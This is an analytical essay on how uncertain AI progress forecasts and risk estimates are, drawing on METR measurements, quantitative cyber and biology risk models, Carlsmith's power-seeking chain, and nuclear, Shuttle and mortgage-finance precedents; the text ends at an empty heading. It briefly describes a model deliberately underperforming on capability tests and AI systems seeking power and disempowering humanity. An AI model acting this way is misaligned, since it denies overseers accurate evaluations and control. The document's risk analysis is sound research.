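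Uncertainty about the time-horizon curve carries over to forecasts based on it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, models when AI will be able to take over programming at a leading company. One of the model's parameters sets how much harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to METR's author, changing that parameter can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050.

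A simplified version shows why. Fourteen doublings would take a horizon of 12 hours to about a century of working time. If the first takes *T* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

If *T* is four months, fourteen doublings take 31 months when *d* is 0.9, 56 months when it is 1, and 112 months when it is 1.1. But after the first four doublings, the path with *d* = 0.9 is only about two months ahead of the path with *d* = 1. The horizons then differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is less than the error bar on a single model's horizon. Much of the forecast period would be over before the data could settle the value of *d*.

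### Longer tasks and real work

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks to tell the strongest models apart. Six months later, it released a larger set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

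The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse when a task calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier METR work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. A time horizon is therefore incomplete without the kind of task it applies to.

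*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may arise because the extrapolations infer horizons from a different index of ability. If the ratio stayed constant, the doubling time would be unaffected. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the benchmark's doubling time will be wrong for real work, and adding longer but equally tidy tasks won't correct it.

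### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI doing the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

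Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. All these estimates are above 1, so the claim that progress sped up is much better supported than the claim that it doubled.

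Including unreleased models also changes the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone still allow the argument that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and then continued at the old rate. In Mowshowitz's view, adding recent internal models makes that argument untenable and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

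"Twice as fast" also assumes that every point on the index represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. Suppose an index goes from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next. The pace has doubled if all points are equal, but it hasn't changed if a point above 110 represents half as much improvement as one below it. The scores would rank the models correctly either way. This objection also applies to time horizons if people read them as a measure of ability rather than of task length.

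METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration has less public support. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see how METR treated the index, but they can't check whether the redacted evidence justifies 80% rather than 50%, or whether another group would have read it the same way. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

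Anthropic's reporting had already shown how little a threshold can mean at this level of uncertainty. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and although Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning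 threshold.

Within a week of METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project had changed its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined the doubled pace with the 80% share and concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts had been the earliest in the group, had previously given even odds that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. Now everyone in the group thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The 1.7 is roughly 2^0.8. METR would not be surprised if the overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3 or had tripled, and the same calculation would then give 1.2 or 2.4.

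## Threat models, risk estimates and risk limits

We can't work out how much more dangerous AI has become just from knowing that AI progress has sped up by a factor of 1.7. The danger depends on who uses the models, what they attempt, what stops them and how much damage follows. A threat model describes, step by step, how an AI system could lead to a harm. A risk estimate puts a number on each step and combines them into a total, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe or $100 million of damage a year. The total can look like a measurement even when most of the numbers used to calculate it are judgments.

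### A ransomware attack in six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step procedure for producing such totals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack and works through one in full. In that example, a criminal group of about ten people enters a medium-sized company's network through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steals the company's data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom.

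The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and methods gives 560 possibilities, and the researchers used historical records and their own judgment to select a few. The second step breaks each scenario into factors:

annual damage = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

The attackers' chance of success is itself the product of their chances of getting through each of nine stages, such as gaining administrator rights and copying the data out of the network.

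The third step estimates every factor for a world without useful AI. The low and high values below are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Input | Low | Most likely | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 | Reported numbers of ransomware users, multiplied by several assumed shares |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | A compromise between three calculations |
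| Success in gaining entry | 25% | 60% | 90% | Judgment, informed by industry reports |
| Success in running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% | Judgment, informed by industry reports |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 | Surveys and payment data |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million | A survey of companies |

Only the last two rows are close to measurements. The researchers estimated the number of groups by starting with about 700 users of rented ransomware, a figure extrapolated from one large gang, and assuming that about a third were groups of the right size. They then multiplied by the shares that attack companies of this size, combine theft with encryption, and enter through software flaws. They used 40% for the share that combine theft with encryption, although published figures for related measures ranged from 30%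 to 96%.

The number of attempts is even harder to observe, because criminals and victims rarely report failures. Dividing the number of known successes by an assumed success rate of 10% gave 350 attempts a year. Two other calculations gave 150 and 400, and the researchers settled on 200. They acknowledge their estimate of how many attacks a group can manage could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Multiplying the most likely values for all nine stages gives a success rate of 6.4%, but the uncertainty in any one of the first three stages makes the second digit meaningless.

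In the fourth step, the researchers choose benchmarks that indicate how much AI might help. They use Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. A model's scores on these are measurements, but the fifth step, which turns a score into an effect on crime, relies entirely on judgment. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, then discussed and revised their answers.

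The sixth step combines the estimates in a simulation that repeatedly picks an expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's stated range and multiplies the values. This produces a distribution of possible damage instead of one figure, but its width depends on how well the experts judged their own uncertainty.

For the other eight scenarios, an AI model played five invented experts. In the one case with both human and simulated estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's. In the espionage scenario, AI appeared to reduce risk, partly because the simulated experts replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which can lower the average even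 if the best guess stays the same.

The instructions to the simulated experts also encouraged spurious precision. They included "Don't just use round increments, be as accurate as you can" and told the model to avoid the word "roughly". An answer of 0.37 may therefore show only that the model followed its instructions.

To test their review process, the researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match and warned a cybersecurity expert that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three, but called one that had been raised from 70% to 90% only "a little high" and suggested 60% for another that had been raised from 50% to 85%. This is encouraging evidence that a reviewer can catch large errors, but it doesn't show that a reviewer can tell 60% from 65%.

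### A measured input from the laboratory

A controlled experiment can replace some of these judgments, though its result may still be imprecise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with leading AI models.

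Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this evidence, AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial therefore didn't show that AI makes beginners less dangerous, and it would be a mistake to enter 0.79 in a risk model as though it had.

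The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. At the rate the researchers observed without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The pooled estimate is more informative than the count of nine successes, but it depends on results on one task being informative about others. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the results.

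Even the pooled figure is risky to multiply across a series of tasks. If AI raised success on each of three tasks by a factor of 1.42, and the chances multiplied, success on all three would rise by a factor of 2.9. The same statistical model estimated an increase for the three core tasks of a factor of only 1.32. AI helped more with some tasks than with others, and people who are good at one task may be good at the next.

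These ranges do not account for differences between the trial and a real attack. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. For models released in late 2026, the trial is more useful as a guide to measuring the effect than as an estimate of its size.

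### How errors multiply

Suppose a risk estimate is the product of six factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale the errors add, and the size of the total grows with the square root of the number of factors:

3^√6 ≈ 15

If the errors all go the same way, nothing cancels:

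3⁶ = 729

An estimate of one in 10,000 could then mean anything from one in 150,000 to one in 670 if the errors are independent, and anything from one in 7.3 million to one in 14 if they are perfectly correlated. Partial correlation gives a range in between. If every pair of logarithmic errors has the same correlation *r*, the combined factor is 3^√(6 + 30*r*), which is about 150 when *r* is 0.5.

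The estimates are likely to be correlated. An expert who overrates AI will probably overrate its help at every stage of an attack. If a model deliberately does badly on a capability test, every estimate based on its score will be too low. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that the error from such a test could outweigh the uncertainty in any other input. Their simulation draws all of one expert's estimates together, which preserves some of the correlation, but it leaves out other links, such as the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it becomes easier.

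In the ransomware example, multiplying the most likely values gives damage of about $100 million a year. Using the low value for every input gives about $29,000, and using the high value for every input gives about $16 billion. Even if the errors are independent, a rough logarithmic calculation puts the 95th percentile about 170 times as high as the 5th. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the width of this range supports that advice.

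### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind in AI safety concerns a much larger harm. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

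| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% |
| This grows until it disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
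| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Small changes in the probabilities can double the product. If the first five were 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, it would be 10.0%, although none of them would have changed by more than 11 percentage points. Few people can defend a judgment about the year 2070 to within that margin. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities reached estimates from well under 1% to more than 70%.

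Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that splitting a claim into stages tends to make the product too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People may overlook how much they would have learned if the early stages had already happened, hesitate to give any stage a probability near 100%, or forget routes to the outcome that skip a stage. Yudkowsky's example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Silver reached by giving Trump even odds at each of six stages. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but multiplying several cautious estimates can produce an overconfident forecast.

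Small biases in the probability of each stage compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If the right probability for each of six stages is 90%, the product is 53%. Someone who lowers every figure to 80% gets 26%, about half the correct value.

Carlsmith's method meets part of this objection by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises. The bias also reverses if the claim is stated as a list of six things that must go right for safety, because the same reluctance to give high probabilities then makes catastrophe look too likely. An analyst can test for the problem by merging stages, estimating the outcome directly, or listing what safety would require, and then comparing the answers. If they differ by a factor of five, that difference is a better guide to the uncertainty than the digits of any one product. A chain that omits a plausible route to catastrophe gives only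 a lower bound on the risk, even if the analyst estimates each stage carefully.

Froolow's 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk* argued that people had drawn the wrong conclusion from such chains. Froolow took a range of estimates for each of Carlsmith's premises instead of a single value, combined them at random and got a heavily skewed distribution. The headline estimate was 1.6%, and more than half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%.

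The low headline figure comes from the choice of average. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%, the ordinary mean is 10.1%, while the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two values, is 2%. Someone deciding whether to pay for protection before learning which value is right should use 10.1%, because that is the probability of the catastrophe given what they know. When the factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so including the uncertainty doesn't reduce the mean risk. The median risk across possible worlds can be very low even when a minority of dangerous worlds makes the overall risk high.

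The spread still matters when choosing between research and precautions. If most of the risk comes from a minority of possible worlds, research that reveals whether ours is one of them could be worth more than a precaution that helps a little in all of them.

### What risk limits require

A risk limit, such as the one-in-a-billion requirement for aircraft software, lets people base a decision on a risk estimate. To show that its AI meets such a limit, a company would need an estimate whose upper end is below the limit. Suppose a regulator allowed a one-in-10,000 annual chance of catastrophe. If the company's estimate were uncertain by a factor of 15 either way, its central value would have to be below one in 150,000. If it were uncertain by a factor of 729, the central value would have to be below one in 7.3 million.

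Most AI companies' safety frameworks avoid this problem by setting limits on capabilities instead. If a model can do a dangerous thing, the company has to add specified safeguards. Showing that a model has a capability requires less evidence than estimating a probability of harm, and the company can test for it before release. But as Murray and colleagues object in the methodology paper, a capability is only the source of a risk. Without some estimate of the harm, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

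Companies that sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, agree to model the most serious risks and estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They can express the result as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". They must also define levels of risk in advance and decide which are acceptable, but they can define those levels by capabilities alone, so the Code doesn't require a numerical limit on risk.

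Researchers have not settled on a limit either. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that established risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk before analysing the risk. They find that emerging practice in AI often conflicts with such frameworks, and that the science is changing too quickly for a stable consensus. They list unresolved problems instead of proposing a standard. A middle course is to sort probabilities into bands that each span an order of magnitude or more, an approach the methodology paper credits to Wisakanto and others. Bands suit this evidence better than percentages, although an error by a factor of 729 could still move a risk across nearly three tenfold bands.

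Companies often state their final risk judgment in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report rated the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". That wording avoids false precision, but readers could take it to mean 1% or one in 100,000, which differ by a factor of a thousand. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as at most 10%, which is far too high to count as a very low risk of catastrophe. A company could keep the words and add a probability range, a time period and a definition of the harm, so that readers could tell whether two companies mean the same thing by "very low".

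A limit can also depend on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which is met if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall pace, rather than what it had observed in current models. Using a forecast avoids the earlier argument over whether a measured speed-up of 1.97 counts as 2, and lets a company act before the danger arrives. But "expects" could mean a 51% chance or a 95% chance. Unless a policy specifies the confidence required, two companies with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the policy.

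### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its conclusion might be that a model can't help someone build a weapon, supported by separate claims about the model's knowledge, the tests and the safeguards. Some researchers assign a probability to each claim and calculate confidence in the conclusion. If the conclusion needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. To raise that chance to 99%, each claim would have to be about 99.9% likely.

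Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested methods for calculating this confidence in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). Of the twelve methods they examined, five used networks of conditional probabilities, five used evidential reasoning that keeps belief and ignorance separate, and two used other approaches. The inventors had usually supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that every method could give an implausible answer.

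Averaging confidence across hazards can hide a failed safeguard. Suppose a method averages confidence over ten hazards, each at 95%, and then someone discovers that the safeguard against one of them doesn't work. Confidence in that hazard's control falls to zero, but the average falls only to about 86%, which still looks high although the system is unsafe.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. They did not show that the methods always fail, and engineers could repair an averaging rule like this one. AI companies have even less experience to validate the methods against than aircraft makers do. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest that ranges and simulation make high confidence in an overall claim possible. Those tools help carry known uncertainty through a calculation, but they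 can't reveal a hazard the argument omits or an assumption all its parts share.

### What a weak estimate can still do

A risk model can support a comparison even when its estimate of total damage is unreliable. Suppose a security measure would cut the ransomware group's chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 35%. In a model that multiplies its factors, this halves the expected damage, whether that damage would otherwise be $29,000 or $16 billion. This holds as long as the measure doesn't change the other factors and the attackers can't easily switch to another route. Murray and colleagues recommend their models for this kind of relative judgment, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first.

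The model can also be used to identify which inputs need better evidence. In the ransomware baseline, the high value for the number of criminal groups is 40 times the low value, a wider range than for any other input. A better count of those groups would reduce the uncertainty in the total more than a more precise benchmark score would. Across all nine scenarios, though, Murray and colleagues found that no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty.

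Breaking the total into factors also helps people find out why they disagree. If one expert expects $10 million of damage and another expects $1 billion, they can compare factors and may find that they expect the same success rate but disagree about how many criminals will try. They can then look for evidence about the number of attempts, which would be much harder if one had written "moderate" and the other "severe".

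The greatest weakness of this approach is the list of scenarios, because a catastrophe nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy based on terrorism insurance. The United States government gives insurers a detailed description of an attack that has never happened, such as a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, and asks them to estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues would have separate teams write such scenarios for AI and estimate their likelihood and cost, then repeat the process. Having to describe the chain of causes in detail could also lower estimates for frightening scenarios that prove implausible. Carpenter and colleagues accept that no such process can make the list complete.

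Numerical estimates are also easier to prove wrong. One of the ransomware models predicts a substantial increase in attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice, so if it doesn't appear, they will have a reason to revise the model. Defences, policing and AI itself will all have changed by then, which will make the result harder to interpret. They also plan to register predictions before running controlled trials of how much AI helps attackers, because fewer things change at once in a trial.

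## Risk numbers in nuclear power, spaceflight and finance

Nuclear engineers multiplied uncertain estimates along chains of events decades before anyone did so for AI, and reactors have now run long enough that we can compare some of the results with what happened. Spaceflight, mortgage finance and the first atomic bomb test allow similar comparisons.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Early American regulators drew up a list of "credible" reactor accidents and required designers to cope with each one, without calculating the chance of an accident. A government study in 1957 described what a very large accident could do, but some of the experts consulted refused to put any probability on it. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a contractor attempted this in 1965 and produced estimates from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion a year. Officials decided not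 to publish the work.

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, tried again and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead the project. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, the official who recruited him: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, took three years and about $4 million. Rasmussen's team drew event trees, which start with a failure such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They also drew a fault tree for each system, tracing its failure back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. They used data on these causes to estimate each system's probability of failure, then multiplied the probabilities along each branch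 to get the probability of that accident. The probabilities of the branches that ended in a melted core added up to about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of five either way, or from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000.

The executive summary made bolder comparisons. It estimated the chance that any of 100 reactors would kill a thousand or more people at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteor striking an American population centre. A table compared an individual's risk of dying in a reactor accident, one in 5 billion a year, with the risk from motor vehicles, one in 4,000. The motor vehicle figure came from a count of 55,791 deaths, while the reactor figure came from multiplying estimates for accidents that had never happened.

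After a congressman complained that the summary was misleading, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain its error bands were too narrow. The data were thin and some of the statistical methods were wrong. The study also dealt badly with common-cause failures, in which one fault, such as a maintenance mistake, disables several supposedly independent systems. Other errors, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, made reactors look too dangerous.

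Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, agreed in a 1979 interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right even though nobody could check them. The nuclear industry's research institute was more confident, arguing in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the results were probably pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

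The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) agreed with Lewis. On 18 January it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. An indicator light led the operators to think the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency water supply. Part of the core melted, although little radiation reached the public. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island put the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant, and more if they couldn't.

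The accident is weaker evidence against the total than it seems. American plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by then. At a rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2%, and at the top of the stated range it was about 10%. American power reactors have since passed 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. One event in 4,000 reactor-years is compatible with any rate from about one in 700 to one in 160,000, even if we ignore the changes engineers have made to the plants. So we can't tell from half a century of operation whether one in 20,000 was right for the reactors of 1975.

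### Ranking the causes of accidents

Rasmussen's team had more success in ranking the causes. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, the standard worst case. The team found that small leaks were much more likely and could also melt the core. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that neither the regulator's research nor its rules adequately reflected this finding. The accident at Three Mile Island involved a small leak, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded from Rasmussen's probabilities that the industry should have expected an accident of that kind within 400 reactor-years.

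Much of the harm therefore came from arguing about the study's total while neglecting its parts, which were available to anyone who could follow them. Lewis and colleagues called the report "inscrutable" because readers could hardly trace a calculation through it, and that must have made the ranking easier to overlook.

As with the ransomware model, a comparison can be sound even when the total is wrong. But a ranking of accident paths is less reliable when errors affect some paths more than others, and it excludes any path the analysts left out. Lewis and colleagues did not accept the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. In March 1975, seven months before the final report came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables.

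Even for small leaks, the team did not foresee the sequence at Three Mile Island, in which operators misread their instruments and cut off water the core needed. It had studied only two plants, neither of that design. Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, a member of the review group, nevertheless said forty years later that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". His judgment is easier to accept for equipment failures than for floods and earthquakes. The study had identified the loss of all electrical power as an important danger, but a tsunami caused this at Fukushima in 2011, and three cores melted.

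The regulator rejected the study's overall risk estimate but kept its method. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or safety requirements, but not as the main basis for a decision. They could estimate an absolute failure probability only where they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis. A later study of five plants, with fifteen more years of data, found similar results, with somewhat lower risks.

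### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring seal in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote an appendix to the official inquiry's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

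The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. All 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last had returned safely, but by the rule of three, that record shows only that the risk was below about 12% per flight. In one document, NASA argued instead that the Shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

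The higher estimates were based on more evidence. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. For the Shuttle's main engines, he started from about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three occurred in the second half of that time, so he guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so this gives a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per flight. The guess is crude, but a reader who expects three surprises instead of one can recalculate the risk.

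Feynman also found a more elaborate calculation that deserved less trust. After earlier flights had damaged the O-rings, analysts fitted a curve in which erosion grew as the 0.58 power of heat. Some measurements were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. Hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". The rings were not designed to erode, so Feynman considered any damage a sign that nobody understood the seal.

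The Shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, a loss rate of 1.5% with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.4% to 5.2%. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The record supports the engineers' order of magnitude but no more precise estimate, partly because the risk changed over time. In 2011 NASA analysts estimated that it had been around 1 in 10 on the early flights and had fallen to about 1 in 90 by the end.

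### What NASA lost by avoiding numbers

NASA had tried probabilistic risk assessment in the 1960s. According to the agency's guide to the subject, someone calculated the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back, and the answer was so low that NASA lost interest in such calculations. The guide introduces this story with the words "Legend has it", so the details are uncertain. A NASA presentation on the method (Boyer, 2018) also dates its return to the years after *Challenger*.

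Some accounts put Apollo's estimated chance of success below 5%. Apollo crews later landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and every crew that left the Earth came back, though three astronauts had died in a fire on the ground in 1967. If the estimate was that low, it was badly wrong for the spacecraft that eventually flew.

NASA abandoned both the estimate and the method used to produce it. *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* (Jones, 2018) argues that the agency then designed the Shuttle without risk analysis, trusting good engineering to make it safe, and produced an unnecessarily dangerous design. Jones calls the decision to forgo risk analysis the ultimate cause of both Shuttle disasters.

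That claim is hard to prove, because budgets and military requirements also shaped the Shuttle, and by 1986 managers had access to realistic estimates and flew anyway. It is easier to defend the smaller claim that, without an agreed calculation, engineers and managers could hold estimates a thousandfold apart and never have to reconcile them. With a fault tree, the managers would have had to say which part they thought was more reliable than the engineers did, and why.

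### Mortgage debt and correlation

Before 2008, banks packaged mortgages into bonds and then packaged many of those bonds into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. They divided each CDO into slices. The bottom slice absorbed the first losses, and the top slice lost money only after the slices below it had lost everything. Credit-rating agencies, paid by the banks that created the CDOs, gave most top slices their best rating, AAA.

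Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) reports that Standard & Poor's put the chance of a AAA-rated collateralized debt obligation defaulting within five years at 0.12%, or about 1 in 850. About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the estimated rate.

Correlation can account for most of an error that large. Suppose a CDO holds 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. Now suppose house prices across the country have a one-in-ten chance of falling sharply, and each bond has a 32% chance of default if prices fall and a 2% chance if they don't. The average is still 5%, but the top slice now has about a one-in-ten chance of losing money. An analyst who estimated every bond's risk correctly but assumed that defaults were independent would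 understate the slice's risk by a factor of about five million.

The agencies did allow for some correlation, but they had little evidence about how much to assume, because their data came mostly from years in which house prices had not fallen nationwide. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that another agency, Moody's, had relied on its analysts' judgment of how closely different mortgage securities were related. The commission also found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Losses on such securities helped bring down or cripple several large banks, and the American government committed about $180 billion to rescue AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed many CDOs.

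A downgrade is not a default, though, and simpler securities did much better. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed privately issued mortgage bonds to the end of 2013 and found that AAA-rated bonds had lost an average of 2.3%, while lower-rated bonds had done far worse. The agencies had ranked these bonds roughly correctly. Their estimates were worst for CDOs, which divided the same risk into tranches a second time and made the estimates depend even more on correlation. A correct ranking was not enough for many investors, who held AAA securities on the understanding that the chance of loss was close to zero.

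### The source of "three in a million"

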